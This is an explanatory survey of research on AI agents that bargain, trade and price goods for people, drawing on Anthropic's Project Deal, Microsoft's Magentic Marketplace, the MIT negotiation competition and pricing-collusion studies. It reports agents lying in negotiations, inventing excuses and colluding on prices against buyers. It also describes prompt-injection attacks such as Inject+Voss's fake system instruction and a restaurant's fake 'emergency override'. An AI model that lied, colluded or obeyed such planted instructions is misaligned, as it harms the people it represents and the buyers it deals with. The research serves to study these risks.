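Agents built on the same model often make the same choice, as the Minecraft agents did when nearly all of them wrote first to Ada. In the August study, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time each named their version of a shared program "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

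A habit can do more damage when all the agents share it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

In another test, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Sending more requests may help a single agent get ahead, but it blocks the system when every agent does it.

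The trading results in Project EVE could change for the same reason. A 43% return in a recorded market is weak evidence of what would happen if a hundred copies of Fable 5 traded in one live market. They would probably choose many of the same products. If they undercut one another, the profit of 24,500 ISK per sale in the earlier example would soon disappear. They might instead match one another's prices and keep the margin high at the expense of human buyers, as AI sellers did in the August study's pricing experiment.

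Conformity also makes it harder for a team to catch a saboteur. Suppose each of three teammates has a 30% chance of spotting a bad proposal. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three always reach the same judgement, the chance stays at 30%. Using a different model for each teammate might bring it closer to 66%, if the models don't share blind spots.

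Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. The teammates in EVE Frontier had different jobs and separate ships, which should have given them somewhat different information, but they still rarely found the saboteur.

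## Bargaining experiments with people and language models

Bargaining experiments can compare people with language models because both can receive the same goods, information and rules. Project EVE could not compare Claude with people because it had no live human traders.

### A market in coloured chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play a trading game in groups of three. A game has chips in two, three or four colours, and each player starts with ten of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Every other colour has a private value for each player, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, moving it from the first to the second creates a surplus of $0.70. The number of green chips given in return determines how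 the two players split that surplus.

Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three offers per game. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, the game randomly picks one of them to make the trade. Everyone can see past offers and how many chips each player holds, but players can't send messages.

The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States, who formed 72 groups and played two games each. Participants received $4 plus their surplus from one randomly chosen game, for an average of $12.24 in total.

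Qian and colleagues then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents. A third kind of participant was a "Bayesian agent", a program written for this one game. It keeps a list of the values the other players might place on the chips and crosses some off after every reply. If it offers five green chips for five blue ones and both players refuse, it crosses off all values below $0.50 for blue. It then makes the offer with the highest expected gain. For example, an offer that would earn it $3 and has a 50% chance of acceptance has an expected gain of $1.50, so the program chooses it over one that would earn $1 with a 90% chance, which has an expected gain of $0.90.

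### What private information costs

The researchers scored each group against the largest surplus a planner could create without leaving anyone worse off, if the planner knew every player's values. No group should be expected to reach that maximum. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when bargainers have private information, no procedure can, in general, be both fully efficient and free of incentives to misreport.

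Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value for an item are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own number. Each reports a number to a broker. If the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports. When both are truthful, every sale that would benefit both sides goes ahead.

But a buyer who values the good at 80 does better by lying if the seller is truthful. Reporting 80 gives an 80% chance of a sale at an average price of 60, for an expected gain of 16. Reporting 53 lowers the chance of a sale to 53% but also lowers the average price to about 40, which raises the expected gain to about 21.

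The seller has the same reason to exaggerate. If each side allows for the other's exaggeration, they can settle on strategies where a buyer with value v reports 2v/3 + 8⅓ and a seller with cost c reports 2c/3 + 25. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With these reports, they trade only when v is at least 25 above c. A buyer at 80 and a seller at 60 report about 62 and 65, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 20. Averaged over all possible pairs, buyers and sellers capture about 84% of the available gains.

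The broker could give both players a reason to be honest by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. A player's own report would then affect only whether the sale happens, not the price that player pays or receives. However, the buyer would pay 60 and the seller would receive 80, so somebody else would have to put in 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when the possible costs and values overlap, as they do here, no procedure can complete every worthwhile trade, reward honesty on both sides, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and do without outside money.

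A low score in the chip game therefore doesn't prove that an agent played badly. A more demanding kind of study compares agents' results with what fully strategic bargainers would achieve given the information they have. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes this comparison for supply-chain bargaining between models.

### Similar totals from different offers

The first three columns of the table give the average surplus as a share of the planner's maximum. The last two describe accepted offers in the three-colour game.

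| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them, but they made quite different offers. People tended to propose even swaps, such as five chips for five, while GPT-4o gave away many chips for a few and sometimes proposed trades that would lose it money.

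The totals can match because the number of green chips paid only affects how the surplus is split. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.30 to the proposer and $0.80 to the partner, a green chip is worth $0.50 to both, and eight blue chips change hands. The trade creates $4.00 at any price. At eight green chips, the proposer gains $1.60 and the partner $2.40. At five, closer to GPT-4o's style, the proposer gains $0.10 and the partner $3.90. At ten, closer to the Bayesian agents' style, the proposer gains $2.60 and the partner $1.40.

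In a group of only GPT-4o agents, a player who gives surplus away on its own turn gets some back on the others' turns, so the equal totals are poor evidence that GPT-4o could replace a human negotiator. Qian and colleagues never had people play against models. In a group of people, a GPT-4o agent would probably have kept making generous offers and received less generous ones in return.

The Bayesian agents may not keep their lead when they trade with people either. They assume that other players accept any trade that earns them something. This is true of their own copies, but people often turn down an offer they consider unfair, even when refusing costs them money.

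GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips too early. In an example from the paper, a player accepted a trade, giving up nine red chips for nine blue ones and gaining $1.80. On the next turn someone made an offer worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left and could not take it.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and later models have far surpassed them. Their generosity may not be typical of language models. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares people with four models, reports almost the opposite fault. Its models took positions at the extremes of the bargaining range and kept to fixed targets regardless of their leverage, while people adapted to the situation.

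### Even splits and honest bids

Agents can also miss a deal that would be better for both sides. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second valued them the other way round. The pair gets 300 points in total if they split both goods evenly, but 400 if each takes all of the good it values more.

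When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they got 75% to 76% of the maximum on average, about what an even split would give them. A fixed format for offers and replies helped Llama 4 Scout reach about 83%, but helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B much less.

The study also included a sealed-bid auction in which three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each agent does best by bidding its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because the seller has no private cost to misreport.

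The right agent won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its other winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors cost nothing against an honest rival bidding 65, and checking only who won would have missed them. But a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth buying if the rival had bid 80, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss if the rival had bid 95.

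Both models are small and weak by current standards, and no people took part. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and did so in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao partly attribute the failures to their own set-up, so the result is not good evidence about the models.

### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model against students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model.

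In the first exercise, students sold a property to the agent and bargained only over the price. Across 68 negotiations the agent took 60.3% of the surplus and the students 39.7%. A harness that tracked the other side's interests and planned each round did not significantly raise the agent's share.

The students always played the seller, and the study has no results from two people bargaining with each other in this exercise. If the scenario favours buyers, part of the agent's lead came from playing the buyer.

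In the second exercise, students and a GPT-5 agent negotiated a job offer with several terms, taking turns as recruiter and candidate. The students had just had lessons on this kind of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the surplus and the agent took 46.2%, but with only 40 negotiations the difference could easily be chance. The result is compatible with either a modest advantage for the students or a small one for the agent.

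Negotiations with several terms also test whether the two sides can enlarge the surplus. In a similar job scenario, 23 pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum on average, and pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96%. Claude Opus 4.5 agents reached only 80%, or 90% with the planning harness. The older GPT-4.1 scored 5.4% for computational accuracy and GPT-5 scored 99.6%, so findings about GPT-4o may not hold for newer models.

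The researchers used a language model to count lies in negotiations between models, and checked its judgements against people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23% when the negotiation covered several terms and 50% when it covered only price. An agent negotiating only over price has little to argue with except claims about costs, urgency and rival offers, which the other side can't check. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus, so an agent trained only to get good prices might learn to lie.

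### Advice or delegation

People can also bargain with a model's help. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) returned to the chip game with 243 people and three kinds of assistant. An advisor suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Each group tried all three, and players could ignore the assistant on any turn. Nobody could see whether another player's offer came from a person or a model.

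All three assistants used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qian and colleagues had found the same model worse than people, since about 90% of its offers traded one chip for one other chip. With a better harness, groups of these agents reached 59.5% of the maximum, compared with 53.7% for people, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of the model.

Groups with access to the delegate scored 8.4 percentage points higher than the earlier human-only groups. The advisor added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6. Yet 44% of participants preferred the advisor, and only 19% the delegate. The researchers argue that people weakened good advice by changing it back towards even swaps.

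This explanation is plausible but uncertain. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three assistants. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, which left people less time to weigh its advice, whereas the delegate acted for them.

Offers that people made by themselves also created more surplus in the delegate games, about $3.11 per accepted trade compared with $2.68 in the advisor games. The researchers believe the delegates' trades improved the market for everyone. But players chose which turns to delegate and may have kept the most obviously profitable offers for themselves.

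### The MIT negotiation competition

Someone who hands a whole negotiation to an agent can still decide how it should behave. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times, over a rental contract, a job offer or the sale of a chair.

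Warm agents, which were told to be friendly and show empathy, tended to do better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves, but hard bargaining also led to more failed negotiations. Suppose a dominant agent takes 65% of the surplus when it reaches a deal but does so in only 60% of negotiations, while a warm one takes 50% and reaches a deal in 90%. Over many negotiations, the dominant agent averages 39% of the available surplus and the warm one 45%.

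MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two contrasting entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and its counterparts often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as it could. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, so warmth and dominance can work together.

The link between warmth and success is a correlation, and contestants who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side treats it.

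The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by ranking its goals and setting a walk-away point. Another successful entry, Inject+Voss, sent the other agent a fake system instruction, much like the false administrator's order in the Diplomacy experiment with chatbots. Inject+Voss used it to ask for the agent's opening, middle and final offers, promising that the answers "will not be visible to me". Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then pressed for terms close to their limits.

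The victims rated Inject+Voss poorly, which placed it in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction and hurt its overall rank. Each negotiation in the competition was independent, so no agent could refuse to deal with Inject+Voss again. The agents ran on models from early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool this way.

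## Markets where agents buy and sell for people

The agents in the MIT competition bargained over goods that nobody owned. In December 2025, employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents sell their belongings, and then had to hand over what the agents sold.

An agent that trades for someone can misunderstand what that person wants, or understand it and still get a poor price. Even if the agent does both jobs well, the market's rules may reward the wrong thing, such as the fastest reply. These failures need different remedies. For example, improving an agent's bargaining does little to help a person if the agent is bargaining for the wrong book.

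### A week of haggling in Slack

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers shaped their agent's standing instructions. Everyone started with $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

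The market ran for a week in Slack, the company's messaging platform. Agents took turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents negotiated in ordinary language, with no fixed format for offers. Once trading began, they could not consult their principals, and the principals could not veto a deal. The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, 46% of the participants surveyed said they would pay for such a service.

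Some purchases show how little the agents knew about their principals. One agent bought an employee exactly the same snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste well, but nobody had told it that he had one. Another agent, while arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. This invented excuse resembles Cicero's about a phone call with its girlfriend. It did no harm here, but an agent might also invent facts about the goods it sells, such as a bicycle's service history.

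### Opus against Haiku

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Participants completed a survey before learning which run was real and that the models had differed.

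The same people offered the same things in every run, so Anthropic could compare what an item sold for with different agents. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. Haiku had asked for $40 and the buyer negotiated the price down, while Opus had asked for $60 and several agents bid the price up.

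The average gaps were smaller. Anthropic estimated them from all 782 deals in the four runs with a model of the form

price = item level + run level + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

where S is 1 if Opus was selling and 0 if Haiku was, and B is the same for the buyer. The item level is what that item tends to fetch, so the model doesn't confuse a good bargainer with someone who owns expensive things. Opus earned $2.68 more per item sold and paid $2.45 less per item bought. The average price was $20.05, so each gap was about an eighth of it. In the real run, people sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7 on average. For someone who traded that much, the choice of model would be worth about $14. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

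Anthropic points out that the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate its haggling skill. This matters for understanding the models, but less for the seller, who gains the same either way.

Most of the gain comes at somebody else's expense. When the bike sells for $65 instead of $38, the buyer pays the extra $27. If a seller and a buyer both switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects almost cancel, and the expected price rises by only 23 cents. If everyone upgraded, people could therefore end up paying more for their agents and trading at much the same prices. They would benefit if stronger agents also found worthwhile trades that weaker ones missed. The two extra deals per Opus user might be such trades, or they might be deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

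Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the gap fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. However, participants chose their own instructions, and an experiment with 69 people could have missed a modest effect. Instructions mattered a good deal in the MIT competition, where contestants wrote whole strategies rather than just a preferred tone.

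### Unequal representation

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

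That account describes an ordinary market well but doesn't quite fit this survey, because Anthropic showed participants the results of all four runs before they answered, without saying which models had produced them. Participants could therefore see what they might have got. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices from their Opus run and 11 preferred those from their Haiku run. This difference could be chance, but even if 60% of all users preferred the Opus result, a sample of 28 would usually not be enough to prove it.

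The survey is therefore consistent with people noticing nothing or with some noticing a little. They may also have cared more about what they got than about two or three dollars. For example, someone who wanted the ruby might prefer the run in which they got it, even at a worse price.

The setting was also unusually friendly. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, their employer provided the $100, and nobody was trying to cheat. One participant asked his agent to be nice because the other traders were his coworkers. A company selling to strangers would have more reason to exploit a weak agent. But people selling a car would probably check prices more carefully than people selling ping-pong balls, and might notice a bad deal sooner.

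Access to strong agents already depends partly on money. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that OpenAI reserves its "dots", personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to two of its paid plans, and that Meta charges people who exceed the free allowance of its Muse agent. Michelle Vaccaro, who studied the MIT competition, sees such agents as an opportunity for people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator, but warns that they could widen inequalities if the well-off get the best ones first.

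People without an agent may also lose sales because of how their advertisements are written, whatever the quality of the product. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products, some described by people and some by language models. The assistants favoured the descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. Project Deal could not test this because everyone in it had an agent.

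### What an agent learns in five minutes

Price gaps are relatively easy to measure. Judging whether an agent bought the right thing is harder, because that requires a separate record of what the person wanted. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, collected such a record.

Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. According to Clubic, 201 people took part. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and a Claude agent then traded on a trading floor to get them a book they would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one the agent produced from the chat.

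Ten books make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). The agents agreed with their principals about which book was better in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic fairly calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent is still wrong on 17 or 18 pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the people themselves. Someone who ranks ten unfamiliar books on Monday might rank them differently on Friday, in which case even a perfect listener would not reach 100%.

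The agents traded well, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals. Skill at bargaining helps an agent get the item it has chosen, but can't make up for poor information about which item its principal prefers. For example, if an agent with 61% agreement can get either of two books, it will choose the one its principal prefers about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

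The two kinds of loss can occur together. For example, a reader might rate three available books 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, while the agent believes the second is the reader's favourite. If the agent trades perfectly, it gets the book rated 6, and the reader loses 3 points because of the misunderstanding. If it also bargains badly and gets the book rated 3, the reader loses another 3 points because of poor trading. Someone who checked the result only against the agent's own ranking would miss the loss from the misunderstanding.

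Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Some agents were told to be ruthless, while others also had to try to make sure that everyone left with a book. According to Clubic, the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Clubic also reports that ruthlessness raised an agent's score by only 0.02 points, while running on Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

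Clubic concludes that users gain more from choosing a powerful model than from careful instructions. That holds for instructions about how hard to bargain. But the scores came from Claude's ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent got what it thought its principal wanted. Agreement was only 61%, so most readers probably had the most to gain from instructions that told the agent more about their taste.

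An agent could learn more by asking more questions, either at the start or just before it closes a deal. One question would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. But each question takes some of the time the agent is supposed to save, so whether to ask should depend on what a mistake would cost. If there is a 20% chance that a $65 purchase is useless to the buyer, the expected loss is $13, which is worth a short message. For $3 ping-pong balls, the same risk gives an expected loss of 60 cents.

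Anthropic seems to be working on how agents should negotiate for their users. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company has been consulting law firms about how lawyers represent a client without crushing the other side. Anthropic wants to know when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation and how suspicious the agent should be of the AI it is dealing with.

### When the fastest offer wins

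In Project Deal, agents took turns in random order, so none could win a sale by answering faster than the others. Many real markets have no such rule. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where speed could matter. Assistant agents bought on behalf of artificial customers, and service agents sold on behalf of artificial businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

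One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches for restaurants, asks them questions, receives order proposals and pays for one. The customer's benefit is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what the meal is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If the average price is $11, V is $22. A suitable meal at $10 gives a benefit of $12, while a meal at $8 in a restaurant without live music gives a loss of $8. An assistant that simply takes the lowest price will often buy something worthless, so it needs to ask about the music first.

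When the researchers gave assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With a realistic keyword search, they and the other commercial models did worse, but still better than a shopper who knew every menu and price and picked the cheapest option without checking the amenities. So these models could handle the conversations but had more trouble finding the right businesses.

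When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its outcomes.

Bansal and colleagues found that every model had a strong tendency to accept the first proposal it received, and they suspect this is part of the explanation. They estimate that it gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. If three restaurants make equally good offers, and the first to arrive is ten times as likely to be accepted as either of the others, it will win 10 out of every 12 orders, or 83%. If it is 30 times as likely, it will win 94%. With a long list of results, the first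 offer is also more likely to come from a restaurant that doesn't suit the customer.

In such a market, a restaurant owner would do better to buy a faster computer than to improve the food or cut prices. Each service agent would serve its principal well by answering at once, but customers would get worse meals. Better assistants could solve the problem by waiting for more offers. The marketplace could also change its rules, for instance by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. Assistants that still took the first offer would then choose more or less at random, which would be fairer to the restaurants but would not find the customer the best meal.

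Sellers can also exploit assistants deliberately. Bansal and colleagues had some restaurants claim false distinctions, such as a Michelin guide listing, and had others invent reviews or warn of food poisoning at nearby competitors. Some restaurants put fake system instructions in their descriptions. In the strongest version, the restaurant issued a fake emergency override saying that a named rival had closed after an E. coli outbreak and instructing assistants not to contact the other restaurants. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested.

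These attacks call for different defences. A harness can label everything a seller writes as untrusted, which should make a fake system instruction easier to ignore. But the label doesn't help the assistant check whether a restaurant is in the Michelin guide. For that, the assistant needs a list it can consult, or a marketplace that verifies such claims before publishing them. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more patient and harder to fool.

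### Replacing haggling with a procedure

Some markets work without negotiation. Many cities, for example, assign school places by asking families to rank the schools and then applying a fixed procedure, called a matching mechanism. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) compared several of these mechanisms with free negotiation between language-model agents. Each participant could have only one match, and they presented the same problem as a job market, high-school admissions and the allocation of nursery places.

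A small example shows how the mechanisms work. Three nurseries have one place each:

- Dana's family prefers South, then North, then East.
- Emil's and Farah's families both prefer North, then South, then East.
- North gives priority to Dana, then Farah, then Emil.
- South gives priority to Emil, then Dana, then Farah.
- East takes anyone.

Under deferred acceptance, the best-known mechanism, each child applies to their favourite, and each nursery provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Dana applies to South, and Emil and Farah apply to North, which keeps Farah. Emil then applies to South, which drops Dana to take him. Dana applies to North, which drops Farah. South also turns Farah down, so she goes to East. Dana ends up at North and Emil at South.

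This result is stable, meaning no child and nursery would both prefer each other to the match they got. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for the families, so no family can do better by lying about its ranking, whatever the others do.

However, Dana and Emil would both like to swap. Farah would be at East either way, but she has priority over Emil at North, so the swap would make the result unstable. A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance allows the swap if Farah agrees to give up a priority that does her no good. Another mechanism, top trading cycles, reaches the same result by letting Dana and Emil trade their priorities, since Dana comes first at North and Emil at South. Top trading cycles is strategy-proof, but under the efficiency-adjusted variant a family can sometimes gain by lying.

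Hoshino and colleagues found that the mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation. Under both forms of deferred acceptance, the agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. People often misreport even when honesty can't hurt them, because they don't see that it is safe or don't trust the procedure.

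However, the agents were not always more truthful under top trading cycles, where lying never helps, than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where it sometimes does, so incentives alone did not explain their honesty. The wording or complexity of the rules may also affect what an agent reports. When lying would help, an honest agent could occasionally leave its principal with a worse place than a shrewd parent would have obtained.

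A matching mechanism can replace bargaining, which makes having a weak agent less of a disadvantage. But the mechanism works only with the rankings it receives, so it can't correct an agent's misunderstanding of what its principal wants. In Project Swap, the agents' rankings disagreed with their principals' on about 39% of the pairs of books, and they would have disagreed just as often if the agents had honestly submitted them to a matching mechanism.

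Mechanisms of this kind would work for a book swap, where everyone brings one item and leaves with one. Project Deal would have been much harder to organise this way, because people wanted different numbers of things, cared about prices and sometimes made unusual offers, such as a day with a dog.

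## Price-fixing between AI sellers

A buyer with a good agent can still pay too much if the sellers have stopped competing. Many sellers already let software set their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 count in which more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Older programs follow rules that people wrote, while newer ones can develop their own strategies. An AI agent with an email account can also write to a rival and propose a price.

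### Competition, agreement and tacit collusion

Suppose two shops sell the same drink, which costs each of them $1.50, and customers always buy from the cheaper shop. If one charges $2.15, the other gains by charging $2.14, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $1.50. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

The shops can avoid it by discussing prices and explicitly agreeing on $2.15. They can also avoid it through tacit collusion, with each shop staying at $2.15 because it expects that if it cuts its price, the other will too.

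A high price alone does not prove collusion, since a seller may have misjudged its customers. Calvano and colleagues therefore call it collusion only when sellers reward high prices and punish cuts, so that no seller gains by undercutting.

### When a high price can last

Economists have a standard condition for when such a threat is strong enough. Suppose n equal sellers offer the same product, and a monopolist would make a profit of M in each period. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns M/n. The discount factor, δ (delta), is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. Every seller charges the monopoly price until one undercuts it, and then they all charge only what the product costs them.

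- A seller that never undercuts earns M/n in every period, which is worth (M/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) today. Call the sum in brackets S. Everything after its first term equals δ times the whole sum, so S = 1 + δS, which gives S = 1/(1 − δ). Keeping to the price is therefore worth M / (n(1 − δ)).
- A seller that undercuts by a cent takes the whole market for one period and earns almost M. After that everyone sells at cost, and it earns nothing.
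- Undercutting does not pay if M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M. Dividing both sides by M and rearranging gives δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five. For example, if M is $100 and δ is 0.7, each of two sellers can expect 50/0.3, or about $167, from keeping to the price, which is more than the $100 gained by undercutting once. With five sellers, each can expect only 20/0.3, or about $67, and will undercut. The threat to sell at cost is also believable, because once everyone else does so, a seller cannot earn more by charging a different price.

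Software makes the condition easier to meet because it detects price cuts quickly. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives a day late is worth about 99.97 cents. That gives a δ of about 0.9997, at which the condition would hold for more than 3,000 sellers. Impatience is therefore unlikely to be the reason online sellers keep competing.

Coordination is a bigger obstacle. A high price can last when the condition holds, but competitive prices are just as stable, and sellers who never communicate have to arrive at the same high price independently. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of laboratory experiments with people, which found that tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost never occurred with four or more. Some later experiments have found it with three or four sellers.

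In theory, price-fixing should also collapse when sellers know the closing date. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so everyone undercuts then. Sellers therefore have nothing to lose by undercutting the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested whether two simple learning programs would find their way to high prices. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores what it has learned in a table. Each row of the table is a situation, here the two prices from the previous period, and each column is a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates one cell:

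new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 10, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate for the next situation is 11. The new estimate is 8.5 + 0.15 × 10.75, or about 10.1. The last part of the formula lets a program learn that price wars are costly. If a price cut pays well today but leads to a situation with poor prospects, the estimate for that cut falls.

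The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often over time. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a "profit gain", which is 0% if profits are at the competitive level and 100% if they match those of a monopolist who owns both firms. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. For the setting they studied most closely, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions.

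To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other program retaliated by cutting its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the second program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program that cut its price first ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases.

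Two further tests support this reading. Programs gained little if they had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish anyone, or if they gave little weight to future profits (a low δ). In theory, a monopoly price can last in this market, where the products differ somewhat, only if δ is at least about 0.4. At 0.35, the average gain was down to 16%, and about 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited set of prices the programs could choose.

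With three firms the gain was 64%, and with four it was 56%. That is a slower decline than in most experiments with people.

### A change of wording

Language models start with some knowledge of pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two GPT-4 agents set prices in nearly the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, price wars or that its competitor was a machine.

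The experiment compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A shopkeeper might write either instruction without thinking of price-fixing.

Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the one about profitability led to much higher prices. Agents given that wording earned close to monopoly profits and sometimes charged more than the monopoly price. A unit cost 1 to produce, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The average price under the wording about sales was 1.69.

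The change in wording seems to have affected what the agents paid attention to, since the second version told them nothing new. Fish and colleagues asked new agents, 20 with each wording, whether a product usually sells more units at a lower price, and all of them said yes.

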